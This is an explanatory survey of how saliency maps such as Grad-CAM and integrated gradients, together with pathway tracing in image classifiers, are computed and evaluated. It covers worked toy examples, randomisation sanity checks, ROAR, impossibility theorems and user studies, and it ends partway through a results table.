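# How well pathway tracing and saliency maps explain image classifier decisions

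## Two ways to explain an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "fire engine". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic, called weights, are learned from example pictures. Anyone with access to the network can read every weight, but a list of eighty million numbers does not show why the network labeled one photograph "zebra" and another "horse".

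Researchers explain an image classifier's decisions in two main ways. A saliency map, or heat map, is an overlay on the input image that shows how much each region matters to the score for a chosen class. Pathway tracing follows the computation from the image through the network's intermediate layers to that score, and identifies the internal units that contributed most to it. The simplest saliency maps need only one backward pass through the network. Examining the network's internals takes more computation and much more of a researcher's time, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks. The extra work is justified only if people learn something about the classifier that the heat map leaves out, and can use it.

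### From pixels to class scores

The convolutional network, the older of the two main designs, uses filters, which are small grids of weights. The network slides each filter across the image and, at each position, multiplies the pixel values underneath by the weights and adds up the products. The resulting grid of responses is called a feature map, or channel. Its values are high wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain slant. A function called ReLU then replaces every negative response with zero, and a pooling step shrinks the map by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Filters in the next layer run over these feature maps instead of the pixels, so they can respond to combinations of simpler patterns.

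The last layers combine everything into one number per class, the class score or logit. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), whose *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* set out the gradient-based saliency map for such networks, used five convolutional layers, with 64 filters in the first and 256 in each of the others, and 1,000 class scores at the end. A final step, the softmax, turns scores into probabilities:

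P(c) = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

Explanations usually start from the score S_c rather than the probability, since the probability of "zebra" can rise just because the score for "horse" has dropped, which has little to do with the evidence for a zebra.

A neuron is one unit inside the network. In a convolutional network, some authors use "neuron" for a whole channel and others for a single value at one position in the channel, so a count of "important neurons" is hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used. A neuron is dead on a given image if its output for that image is zero, which ReLU makes common.

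*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, the newer design. The model cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers), and adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. An image of 224 by 224 pixels cut into patches of 16 by 16 gives 196 vectors. The model also uses one more vector, the class token, which does not represent any patch, and it computes the class scores from that token's final state.

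Each layer of the transformer has two blocks. The attention block contains several heads that work side by side, and each head brings information from one position to another: for every position it computes a set of weights over all positions, then adds up their (transformed) contents in those proportions. The MLP block, short for multi-layer perceptron, transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither block overwrites what was there before. Each adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. Leaving out a normalisation step, layer ℓ computes

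z′_ℓ = z_(ℓ−1) + Attention_ℓ(z_(ℓ−1))
z_ℓ = z′_ℓ + MLP_ℓ(z′_ℓ)

so the final state is the starting vectors plus the output of every block along the way. The smallest model that Dosovitskiy and colleagues built has 12 layers with 12 heads each and 86 million weights. In a convolutional network a filter covers only a small neighbourhood. A transformer's attention can connect opposite corners of the picture in the first layer, so the route from a patch to the class score may be harder to follow by eye.

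The running total makes up for some of that, because it can be split back into its terms. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, did this for CLIP, a model that matches images with text and can classify a picture by comparing it with a sentence for each class. They wrote the image's final vector as a sum over layers, heads and patches, then replaced the direct contributions of all MLP blocks with their averages. In the version called ViT-L-14, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, fell only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Doing the same to all attention layers before the last four also reduced accuracy little. But this method counts only what a block adds directly to the final total, so an early layer that matters because later layers build on its output looks unimportant. The search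 space is also still large. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026), an audit of the same architecture, started from 384 heads.

### Gradients, ablation and patching

Almost every method in this field rests on one of three operations.

A gradient measures how fast the class score changes when each pixel changes a little. Near a given image, the network behaves roughly like a weighted sum of the pixels, with the gradient as the weights. Simonyan and colleagues made their saliency map from the size of the gradient at each pixel, using the largest value across the three colour channels. The computation runs backwards from the score to the image, and a ReLU unit lets the gradient through only if the unit was active. Later methods such as Grad-CAM take the gradient at a late layer rather than at the pixels.

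Ablation switches a unit off, by setting it to zero or to its average over many images, and records what happens to the output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, find the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for most units. According to *The Hydra Effect* (2023), zeroing also typically puts a network into a state unlike those it had in training. When researchers removed one component from language models, other components made up for about 70% of the lost effect. An ablation can therefore make an important unit look minor.

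Activation patching replaces a value inside the network with the one it computes on another image. The choice of that image determines what the experiment tests. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) cut the object, such as a zebra, out of a photograph and use a second program to fill the hole with plausible background. Copying a unit's value from the run on the original image into the run on the altered one tests whether the unit is sufficient to restore the answer, and copying in the opposite direction tests whether it is necessary to maintain the answer.

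### Where, what and how

A heat map shows where the evidence for a label lies. If the bright patch is on the dog's head, the head influenced the label, but the map doesn't show what the network detected there. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) gives an example in which fur contributed more than the eye to the label "dog", which an ordinary heat map does not make obvious. Some properties also have no location. Gandelsman and colleagues note that a heat map cannot show how an object's size or shape affected the output.

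*A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) calls a saliency map an implicit explanation because the map is only a mask over the picture, and the viewer supplies the sentence "it chose this class because of that part". Viewers tend to do this without noticing, and two people may well explain the same map differently.

A further question is how the detections combine. Suppose one unit responds to wheels and another to windows, and both feed the score for "bus". The score might need both, or either might be enough. Heimersheim and Nanda's abstract version of this case shows why the direction of patching matters. If the score needs both, restoring the wheel unit alone in a picture without a bus has no effect, while removing it from a bus picture breaks the answer. If either is enough, restoring the wheel unit alone produces the answer, while removing it alone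 has no effect. Even a complete list of important units therefore doesn't show how they combine. Żukowska and colleagues make this objection to earlier work on vision models, which in their view established which information a network encodes but not how it travels.

A pathway, in the general sense, is a set of internal units and connections that links input to output. A circuit is a pathway that its proposers say performs a specific job. Its nodes are units or features, and its edges are the connections between them. Gradient methods can be applied to internal units as well as pixels, and Barez and colleagues observe that pathway tracing and heat maps begin to overlap when they are. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes research on the internals of vision transformers as "still emerging".

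### Two networks with the same heat map

A toy example makes the difference exact. Take an image of two pixels, x1 and x2, and two networks with two hidden units each:

Network A: ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2)
Network B: ReLU(x1 + x2) − 5 · ReLU(x1 + x2 − 3)

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Output at (1,1) | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient at (1,1) | (1,1) | (1,1) |
| Output at (1,1) without the first hidden unit | 1 | 0 |
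| Output at (1,1) without the second hidden unit | 1 | 2 |
| Output at (2,2) | 4 | −1 |

The gradient maps are identical at (1,1). Covering a pixel does not distinguish the networks either, because both output 1 when one pixel is zero. They give the same output for every image whose pixels are non-negative and add up to 3 or less. Only examining their internal computations shows that A handles the pixels separately and B adds them first.

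By some standards, missing this is not a defect of the heat map. Zhang and colleagues list "implementation invariance" among the properties that researchers have demanded of a good map. It means that networks that compute the same function should get the same map, whatever their wiring. Around (1,1), the two maps meet that requirement. But the networks' outputs diverge where the pixels add up to more than 3, and neither map shows this. Extending the gradient from (1,1) to (2,2) predicts 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 for both networks, which is right for A and wrong by five for B.

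A trace that covers only the units active at (1,1) does no better. It omits B's second unit, which is dead there, and the remaining ReLU(x1 + x2) also gives 4 at (2,2). Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, argue that a neuron that is dead for an image contributes nothing to the response on that image. That is reasonable for (1,1) if zero is the baseline, but the same unit determines B's output at (2,2).

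Patching reveals the effect of B's second unit. The unit has the value 1 at (2,2), and copying that value into the run on (1,1) lowers the output from 2 to −3. Ablating the unit on (1,1) by setting it to zero changes nothing, because it is already zero, but setting it to 0.5, its average over the two images, lowers the output to −0.5. With only two hidden units, one could also find the −5 by reading the weights.

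A second heat map, drawn at (2,2), would also expose B, since the gradient there is (−4,−4) for B and (1,1) for A. The example therefore doesn't prove that tracing is superior, because part of tracing's apparent benefit comes from having tried the right second image.

### Faithfulness and understanding

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes. Every study measures it in its own way. Żukowska and colleagues call a circuit faithful if the network performs its task almost as well when they restrict the computation to that circuit, with a tolerance ε for the loss. Barez and colleagues separate two scores:

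necessity = 1 − (performance with the circuit ablated / full performance)
sufficiency = performance with only the circuit active / full performance

For the first hidden unit of Network B at (1,1), with the output as the measure of performance, necessity is 1 − 0/2 = 1 and sufficiency is 2/2 = 1. Despite these perfect scores, the unit alone gives 4 at (2,2), where the network gives −1. In Network A, the first unit scores 0.5 on each measure. Heimersheim and Nanda state the general rule that patching results hold only for the kind of inputs used in the experiment. Real circuits rarely reach perfect scores, and Barez and colleagues say they usually explain 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

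Part of a network can reproduce the full network's output but poorly explain how the full network produced it. Khakzar and colleagues found that a search for the smallest part of a network that preserves its output can select neurons that were inactive in the original run and became active only because the search had removed others.

Whether a person understands an explanation is separate from whether it is faithful. The full set of weights is perfectly faithful but useless to almost everyone. Zhang and colleagues accept a similar consequence of their definition of interpretability, under which the source code of the Linux operating system is interpretable even if it overwhelms the developer who reads it. An explanation that is easy to understand but unfaithful is probably more dangerous. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often demonstrate how understandable their results are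 and pay less attention to whether they are faithful, which rewards persuasive explanations. Asking people which explanation they like best does not help, because they may prefer one that is persuasive but wrong.

Understanding needs tests of its own, and three of them apply to heat maps and circuits alike:

1. Predicting the classifier on new images. People study explanations and then guess the classifier's output on pictures they have not seen. The gain is their accuracy with the explanation minus their accuracy without it.
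2. Finding its faults. People try to identify the cause of errors, for instance that a classifier recognises waterbirds by the water behind them. Such a cue, which goes with the class in the training pictures but is not part of the object, is a shortcut.
3. Changing its behaviour as intended. Someone uses the explanation to choose an edit, and the edit has to repair the error without damaging the rest.

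Barez and colleagues propose all three kinds of human experiment, but warn that such studies are expensive and that a circuit diagram may make sense only to specialists.

An early example of the third test used CLIP. After working out what many of the model's attention heads respond to, Gandelsman and colleagues removed those associated with the misleading cue in Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures built around the water shortcut. Accuracy on the group of pictures that the model handled worst rose from 48% to 73%. Knowledge of the model's internals made this repair possible, but the repair does not show that anyone could now predict how the model would classify a new photograph. Conversely, according to Barez and colleagues, a mechanism that has survived causal checks does not automatically give reliable control over the behaviour.

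## How Grad-CAM and other saliency maps mark the evidence for a class

### Gradients at the pixels

The gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues treats the network, close to one particular image I₀, as a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant b. For the score S_c of class c, the formulas are:

S_c(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀
M_ij = the largest |w| among the colour channels of pixel (i, j)

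The saliency map M uses absolute values, so it doesn't separate pixels that would raise the score when brightened from pixels that would lower it. Simonyan and colleagues warn that the map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object. When they needed the whole outline, they used a second program to extend the bright region to neighbouring areas of similar colour.

Sensitivity differs from contribution. A pixel may have contributed a lot to a score that has since levelled off and no longer responds to it, a problem known as gradient saturation. Integrated gradients addresses it by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image x̄, often plain black, to the actual image x:

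IG_i = (x_i − x̄_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂x_i (x̄ + α(x − x̄)) dα

The resulting values add up to S(x) − S(x̄), a property called completeness. For example, Network B from the toy example, ReLU(x1 + x2) − 5 · ReLU(x1 + x2 − 3), has a gradient of −4 for each pixel at (2,2). Along the line from (0,0) to (2,2), the gradient is 1 for the first three quarters and −4 for the last quarter, which averages −0.25. Multiplying by the pixel value 2 gives −0.5 per pixel, and the two pixels add up to −1, the network's output at (2,2).

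Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score and distributes it backwards, one layer at a time. If a unit received 3 from one unit below it and 1 from another, those two units get three quarters and one quarter of its share. A variant, ε-LRP, adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by nearly zero. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) cites a proof that for ReLU networks without additive constants, ε-LRP gives the same pixel values as multiplying the gradient by the input. In those networks, going through the layers this way adds nothing to the final heat map, even though it seems much closer to following the computation than taking a gradient does.

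### Grad-CAM by hand

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stop the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. Late layers respond to object parts and other class-related content, and the fully connected layers after them lose the information about position, so the last convolutional layer looks like the best compromise. The method has four steps:

1. Run the image through the network and keep that layer's feature maps A^k.
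2. Compute the gradient of the class score y^c with respect to every value in each map, and average it over the map's Z positions. This gives one weight per map.
3. Add up the maps with these weights and set negative totals to zero.
4. Enlarge the result to the size of the image.

α_k^c = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂y^c/∂A^k_ij
L^c = ReLU(Σ_k α_k^c A^k)

Selvaraju and colleagues call α a neuron importance weight, so "neuron" here means a whole channel.

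For example, a layer might have two 2×2 feature maps. Map 1 is 4 at the top left, map 2 is 2 at the bottom right, and all other values are 0. The average gradients are (0.5, −0.5) for "cat" and (−0.5, 0.5) for "dog".

| Position | Map 1 | Map 2 | Cat total | Cat map | Dog total | Dog map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
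| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The cat map marks only the top left and the dog map only the bottom right, although both come from the same feature maps. The method is called class-specific because a different class gives different weights and therefore a different map. Older methods often are not class-specific. Guided backpropagation, which computes the gradient map but sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, gave nearly identical pictures for "tiger cat" and "boxer" on Selvaraju and colleagues' photograph of a cat and a dog.

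The ReLU in step 3 removes the −1 at the bottom right of the cat total, which was evidence against "cat". Selvaraju and colleagues use it because they want only regions that support the class, and they report that without it the maps sometimes highlight more than the desired class. To see the opposing evidence, they negate the gradients, which in this example marks the bottom right with a 1. Researchers also tend to rescale each map to a fixed colour range before viewing it. This makes the cat's 2 and the dog's 1 equally bright, so the two maps no longer show which class the network preferred.

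Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16, a convolutional network, gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer" about 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still found the dog and the cat. They count this as robustness, but it is at least as worrying as it is reassuring, because the maps hardly changed when the network's decision changed completely. In *Rethinking interpretation*, Akhtar and Jalwana (2023) give a reason to expect such cases. A method that takes the label as given and looks for the pixels that favour it can produce the map that an ideal classifier would have, whatever the actual classifier predicted.

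Grad-CAM is also coarse. Its map has 14 by 14 cells for VGG-16 but only 7 by 7 for ResNet, a later convolutional design, according to *CAMERAS* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2021). When the 7 by 7 map is enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, 99.9% of the values come from interpolation. Each cell covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, so a bright patch over a dog's eye is weak evidence that the eye itself mattered. Step 2 also loses detail because it replaces the gradients at all positions with a single average. Jalwana and colleagues explain that the individual gradients are too noisy to use directly. Guided Grad-CAM restores fine detail by multiplying the map by the output of guided backpropagation, but this has drawbacks, which the tests below show.

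To test how well saliency maps match the network, Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 images one at a time, recorded how much the class score changed, and compared the result with each method's map. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Even the higher figure is weak for a method meant to show which regions matter. Selvaraju and colleagues also report that boxes drawn around Grad-CAM's bright regions missed the object in 56.5% of ImageNet images, against 61.1% for the plain gradient. Box scores are a poor measure of faithfulness, because if a classifier recognises waterbirds by the water, a faithful map should highlight the water and miss the bird.

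### Why this class, and why not that one?

A class-specific map can highlight evidence that classes share, so it does not necessarily explain why the network chose one class over another. Suppose the layer in the example above has a third feature map, which responds to fur, with the value 6 at the top right and an average gradient of 0.5 for both classes. The brightest cell in both heat maps is now the top right, with the value 3. Fur raises the cat and dog scores equally, so this cell helps explain the cat score but not why the network chose cat over dog. Taking the gradient of the difference S_cat − S_dog gives the three feature maps weights of 1, −1 and 0, and the heat map then marks only the top left, with the value 4.

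Taking the gradient of the probability instead of the score also produces a comparison between classes. With two classes, the gradient of log P(cat) equals P(dog) times the gradient of S_cat − S_dog. With a thousand classes, cat is compared with an average of all the classes, weighted by their probabilities. Using the cat score alone, as Grad-CAM does, is therefore a choice to explain "why cat?" rather than "why cat and not another class?".

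Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, argue that users rarely want to see only the evidence for a single class. They call maps for a single class pointwise and maps for a comparison contrastive, and they place Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients among the pointwise methods. They also distinguish a class such as "husky" from a group such as "dog". Fur texture may distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but not a dog from a cat. A viewer who doesn't know which question a map is meant to answer can easily misread it.

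Changing the baseline can also produce contrastive maps. To compare two classes, *GANMEX* (2020) replaces the black baseline image in integrated gradients with a generated image of the other class, and reports better results than with a baseline of zeros.

### Scrambling the network's weights

A heat map can look convincing simply because it resembles the picture. Adebayo and colleagues compared several saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which involves no classifier, and found them strikingly similar. They then tested whether the maps depend on what a network has learned.

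"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaces the weights of Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, with random numbers in 17 blocks, working from the output to the input. After each block, it compares the new saliency maps with the originals, using rank correlation of the pixel values and two measures of visual similarity. It repeats this test on smaller networks trained to classify handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST). In a second test, it shuffles the training labels, trains a network until it has memorised more than 95% of them, and compares that network's maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

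The plain gradient and Grad-CAM reportedly pass both tests, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail: their maps did not change however much of the network was randomised. Anyone who used these two methods to look for errors in a classifier would get about the same picture from one that had learned nothing.

The signed values of integrated gradients and gradient-times-input maps lost their correlation with the originals almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Their absolute values stayed similar, however, and the outline of the bird in the test picture was still visible after several blocks had been randomized. This happens because both methods multiply by the input. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by random numbers, the image's structure still dominated the result. On MNIST the background is zero, so the product is zero there whatever the network does.

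Grad-CAM doesn't clearly pass the test. In Adebayo and colleagues' plot for Inception v3, its scores on structural similarity, one of the visual measures, are among the highest, along with those of the two methods that fail. The map's coarseness probably explains much of this, since two smooth blobs enlarged from a small grid tend to look alike. The order of randomisation matters too. When only the layers above the last convolutional one are random, the feature maps A^k are still the trained ones and only the weights α have changed. In the hand-worked example, random weights of 0.3 and 0.2 give 1.2 at the top left and 0.4 at the bottom right. The map now marks both animals, but the empty cells are still empty, as they would be with any weights. Part of the similarity is therefore built into the method, and a high score doesn't show that Grad-CAM ignores the network. *Shortcomings of Top-Down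 Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises tests that randomise in this order.

Other groups have repeated the test with mixed results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports the main finding, since every method that backpropagates gradients unmodified reacted to random weights. For integrated gradients, the rank correlation fell close to zero once the last layer was random. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes the verdict on guided backpropagation, arguing that the outcome depends on the images. If a picture contains one object, a trained network and a random one may both produce a map of that object, because there is nothing else to highlight. The paper therefore uses pictures with several objects, only one of which determines the label, so that a good map has to leave some objects out. Guided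 backpropagation and the plain gradient both pass this version of the test.

The objection is good, and it weakens the evidence from the original failures more than the evidence from the passes. A pass was never strong evidence. A method that scrambled the network's weights into meaningless noise would pass, because its output would change whenever any weight changed.

### Removing the marked pixels

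If a map marks the pixels that matter, deleting them should lower the classifier's accuracy. But an image with deleted pixels is unlike anything in the training data, so accuracy falls whichever pixels are deleted. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. ResNet-50 had 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet, which fell to 0.5% when 90% of the pixels, chosen at random, were replaced with the average colour. When they trained a new network on images altered in the same way, it reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the altered images, because the remaining tenth of the pixels still contained most of the information the network needed.

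Their benchmark, ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore retrains the network after removing pixels. For each saliency method, they ranked the pixels of every training and test image by estimated importance, replaced the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% with the average colour, trained five new networks from scratch and measured their accuracy. Removing the pixels that a good method ranks highest should lower accuracy more than removing random pixels does. They tested 18 variants on ImageNet and on sets of bird and food photographs.

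The plain gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients all did worse than random removal on all three datasets and at every level of removal, and no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of 15 noisy copies of the image, did not help. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the values before averaging, and VarGrad, which uses the variance of the noisy maps, did far better than random. Hooker and colleagues could not explain why, but noticed that these two remove whole objects while the others remove scattered pixels.

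That observation may explain much of the ranking. Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so a network can fill in scattered gaps from the surrounding pixels, but it can't do this for a solid hole. ROAR would then rank smooth, blob-like maps higher even if they were no more faithful.

Grad-CAM, which produces smooth, blob-like maps, was absent from the original experiment, but two later papers tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), it was among the methods that did much better than the rest, while integrated gradients did poorly despite its mathematical guarantees. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that accuracy did not drop for integrated gradients and guided backpropagation until 70% of the pixels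 had been removed. Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's own method. The researchers suspected that smoothness was the reason, so they blurred their own maps, and the small gap closed. Smoothness can't fully explain the results, because the unblurred maps had also identified important pixels, but its effect makes small differences between methods on ROAR uninformative.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a network retrained for this test can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. If a map cuts a bird-shaped hole out of every bird picture, the hole gives the label away, and an accurate map gets a bad score. Another objection is that the retrained network is not the one the map explains. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that if accuracy falls by more than it does under random removal, the original network very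 likely used those pixels too. If accuracy stays high, that is weaker evidence that the original network ignored them. It may have relied on the water behind a bird, as the map showed, while a new network trained without the water learned to recognize the bird instead.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, approach the matter through mathematics. They consider someone who sees only the value that a method assigns to a feature (for images, a pixel) and has to decide how the network's output would respond to a change in that feature. For example, would raising it raise the score, or lower it? The person's answers have a specificity, the chance of being right when one hypothesis holds, and a sensitivity, the chance of being right when the other holds. Someone who ignores the map and flips a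 coin, fair or biased, gets specificity + sensitivity = 1. The theorem states that for a certain kind of method the guaranteed performance is no better:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

It covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete, as described above, if its values add up to the difference in output between the image and the baseline. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the value it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP both have these properties. SHAP is a widely used method that splits the output among the features by a rule from game theory.

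There are two assumptions:

- The baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of changes in question, and the feature must be able to take values beyond that range. A black baseline satisfies this for most pixels, though not for one that is already almost black.
- The family of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the image with simple, piecewise linear behaviour further away. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

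A single pixel can illustrate the proof. Suppose its value x ranges from 0 to 2, with the baseline at 0 and the actual image at 1, and consider the models |x − 0.5|, −|x − 0.5| and the constant 0. Each model gives the same output at 0 as at 1, so any complete method must assign the pixel the value 0 in all three. But brightening the pixel raises the first model's output, lowers the second's and leaves the third's unchanged, and a person can't tell from the 0 which model it is. The plain gradient at 1 does distinguish them, since it is 1, −1 and 0 respectively. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always detects sensitivity if the changes are small enough, and they stress that it can fail for larger ones.

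The theorem concerns whether a method is guaranteed to work for every model in the family, including models that training would never produce, so by itself it doesn't show that integrated gradients misleads people about ordinary networks. To test trained networks, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks on each of three sets of small images (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). They changed single pixels by up to a tenth of their range and compared the true effect with the effect the maps implied. All the methods, including the plain gradient, performed close to random guessing on images. On tables of data with about ten features each, the gradient and other local methods sometimes did much better.

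The image result is striking, but judging saliency maps by single pixels is a strict test, because one pixel barely affects the class of a photograph and people read heat maps by region. The experiments also left out Grad-CAM, and the theorem doesn't apply to it as it stands, because its ReLU breaks completeness. In the worked example, the cat total is 1 before the ReLU and 2 after it. The fact that the theorem doesn't cover Grad-CAM doesn't show that Grad-CAM is reliable.

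*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) understates the theorem by calling it unsurprising on the grounds that nobody would expect a simple list of values to capture a highly non-linear function. The models in the one-pixel example have at most two straight pieces, and the proof by Bilodeau and colleagues needs at most two outside the neighbourhood of the image. *Sum-of-Parts* also proves that, in very simple functions, a single group of correlated features is enough to make ordinary attribution fail. It proposes assigning values to groups of features instead of individual ones, which for images would mean regions.

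Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the network directly instead of using a saliency map when the question is precise enough. For example, someone can test whether a ten-pixel watermark affects the output by varying those pixels, but only if they already suspect the watermark. For a network whose output never changes faster than its input, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether a 5% change in the input changes the output by more than 1%, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms.

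### Evaluation in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the old tests and still read more into the results than they support. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the randomisation test to HiT, a vision transformer designed to be easier to interpret. The maps changed a great deal when the weights were random. This shows only that the maps depend on the weights, but the paper takes it as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees.

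ROAR has a similar history. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), in its current version for a 2026 workshop on the internals of neural networks, lists about a dozen papers that rely on ROAR, including one from 2025. It reports a persistent bias linked to blurriness in both ROAR and a related benchmark, ROAD, and advises more caution in using them. This fits what the CIFAR-10 experiment with blurred maps suggested five years earlier.

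The newer work tries to match the test to the question. Elisha and colleagues object that the usual deletion tests follow the score of one class only. In the fur example, such a test would reward a map for marking the fur even if the viewer wanted to know why the network chose "cat" over "dog". They propose four measures, and the one for pairs of classes works as follows. Take a map that is supposed to show why the network would favour class B over class A. Black out its brightest 10% of pixels, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and at each step record the gap between the two probabilities:

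CCS = area under the curve of P(A) − P(B) as the blacked-out share grows

If the map is right, removing the pixels it marks hurts B more than A, and the score is high. Elisha and colleagues apply their measures to ten saliency methods on four network designs and three datasets. They don't retrain the networks, so the problem that led Hooker and colleagues to develop ROAR also affects their measures. The trends were consistent when the holes were filled with blur or noise instead of black, which suggests that the comparison between methods doesn't depend on the fill. It is still unclear how much of each score comes from the network's response to pictures with most of their content missing.

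## What people can do with a saliency map

The tests described so far compare saliency maps with the network and involve no users. Since 2020, several research groups have given people a task, such as guessing a classifier's answer, and measured how well they did with maps to help them. These groups often report a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the measured one if the maps had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. They also often report the effect size η² (eta squared), which is the share of the variation in people's scores that is associated with the group they were in.

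### Predicting the classifier's output

For *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in a photograph. The network was VGG-16, retrained to recognise 20 kinds of object. For each of 14 test photographs, participants studied 12 similar photographs along with the network's answers. Half of the participants also saw LRP maps of those 12 examples. Nobody saw a map of the test photograph, which could have given the answer away.

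Participants with maps predicted 60.7% of the network's answers correctly, against 55.1% for the others (p = 0.045, η² = 0.063). That is less than one extra correct prediction across the 14 test photographs. Both groups would have done better by always answering "yes", which would have scored 71.4% because the network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, four times wrongly. Participants had some hint of this from the examples, where the network had reported the animal in nine of every 12. Instead, they seem to have assumed that the network was usually right. Their predictions implied a correct answer 67.3% of the time, but the network was right on only 42.9% of the test photographs.

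People were worst at predicting the network's errors, where predictions would have been most useful. Across both groups, they correctly predicted 46.9% of the cases in which the network detected an absent animal and 36.7% of the cases in which it missed one. (The paper's conclusion gives 49.2% and 43.8%, apparently for the group with maps.) A map helps little when the network misses an animal, because it usually highlights almost nothing. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their design doesn't allow firm conclusions about the separate kinds of error.

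The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network used. In the group with maps, 83.9% of the features named were things a map can highlight, such as legs or ears, compared with 54.6% in the group without maps (η² = 0.295). People without maps mentioned the background and colour more often. Alqaraawi and colleagues suspect that maps may distract viewers from properties with no location, such as contrast and lighting. A person who notices the legs still doesn't know how far the score would drop without them.

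### Huskies, leaves and foxes

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence in favour of heat maps. The study used three sets of pictures, each with two classes, and analysed data from about 240 online participants per set, in eight groups of about 30. Each person studied five pictures with the network's answers, then predicted its answers on seven new pictures without maps, and did this three times. While studying, six groups each saw maps from a different method, one group saw no maps, and one saw maps of whatever tends to catch the eye, computed without the classifier. This last group tested whether any map would help simply by making people look harder.

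The first set came from a well-known earlier experiment, in which a network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. The second contained leaves of two plant families that are hard to separate by shape, and the third contained kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, which ResNet-50 often confuses. For the huskies and the foxes, the network got half of the pictures wrong, so people who only recognised the animal would predict the network's answers badly. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the three cycles. An asterisk marks a significant gain over seeing no maps.

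| Maps seen while studying | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Plain gradient | 65.6 | 84.8* | 60.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1 | 83.4* | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0* | 85.0* | 55.6 |
| Occlusion (covering patches) | 74.9* | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5* | 82.6 | 53.7 |

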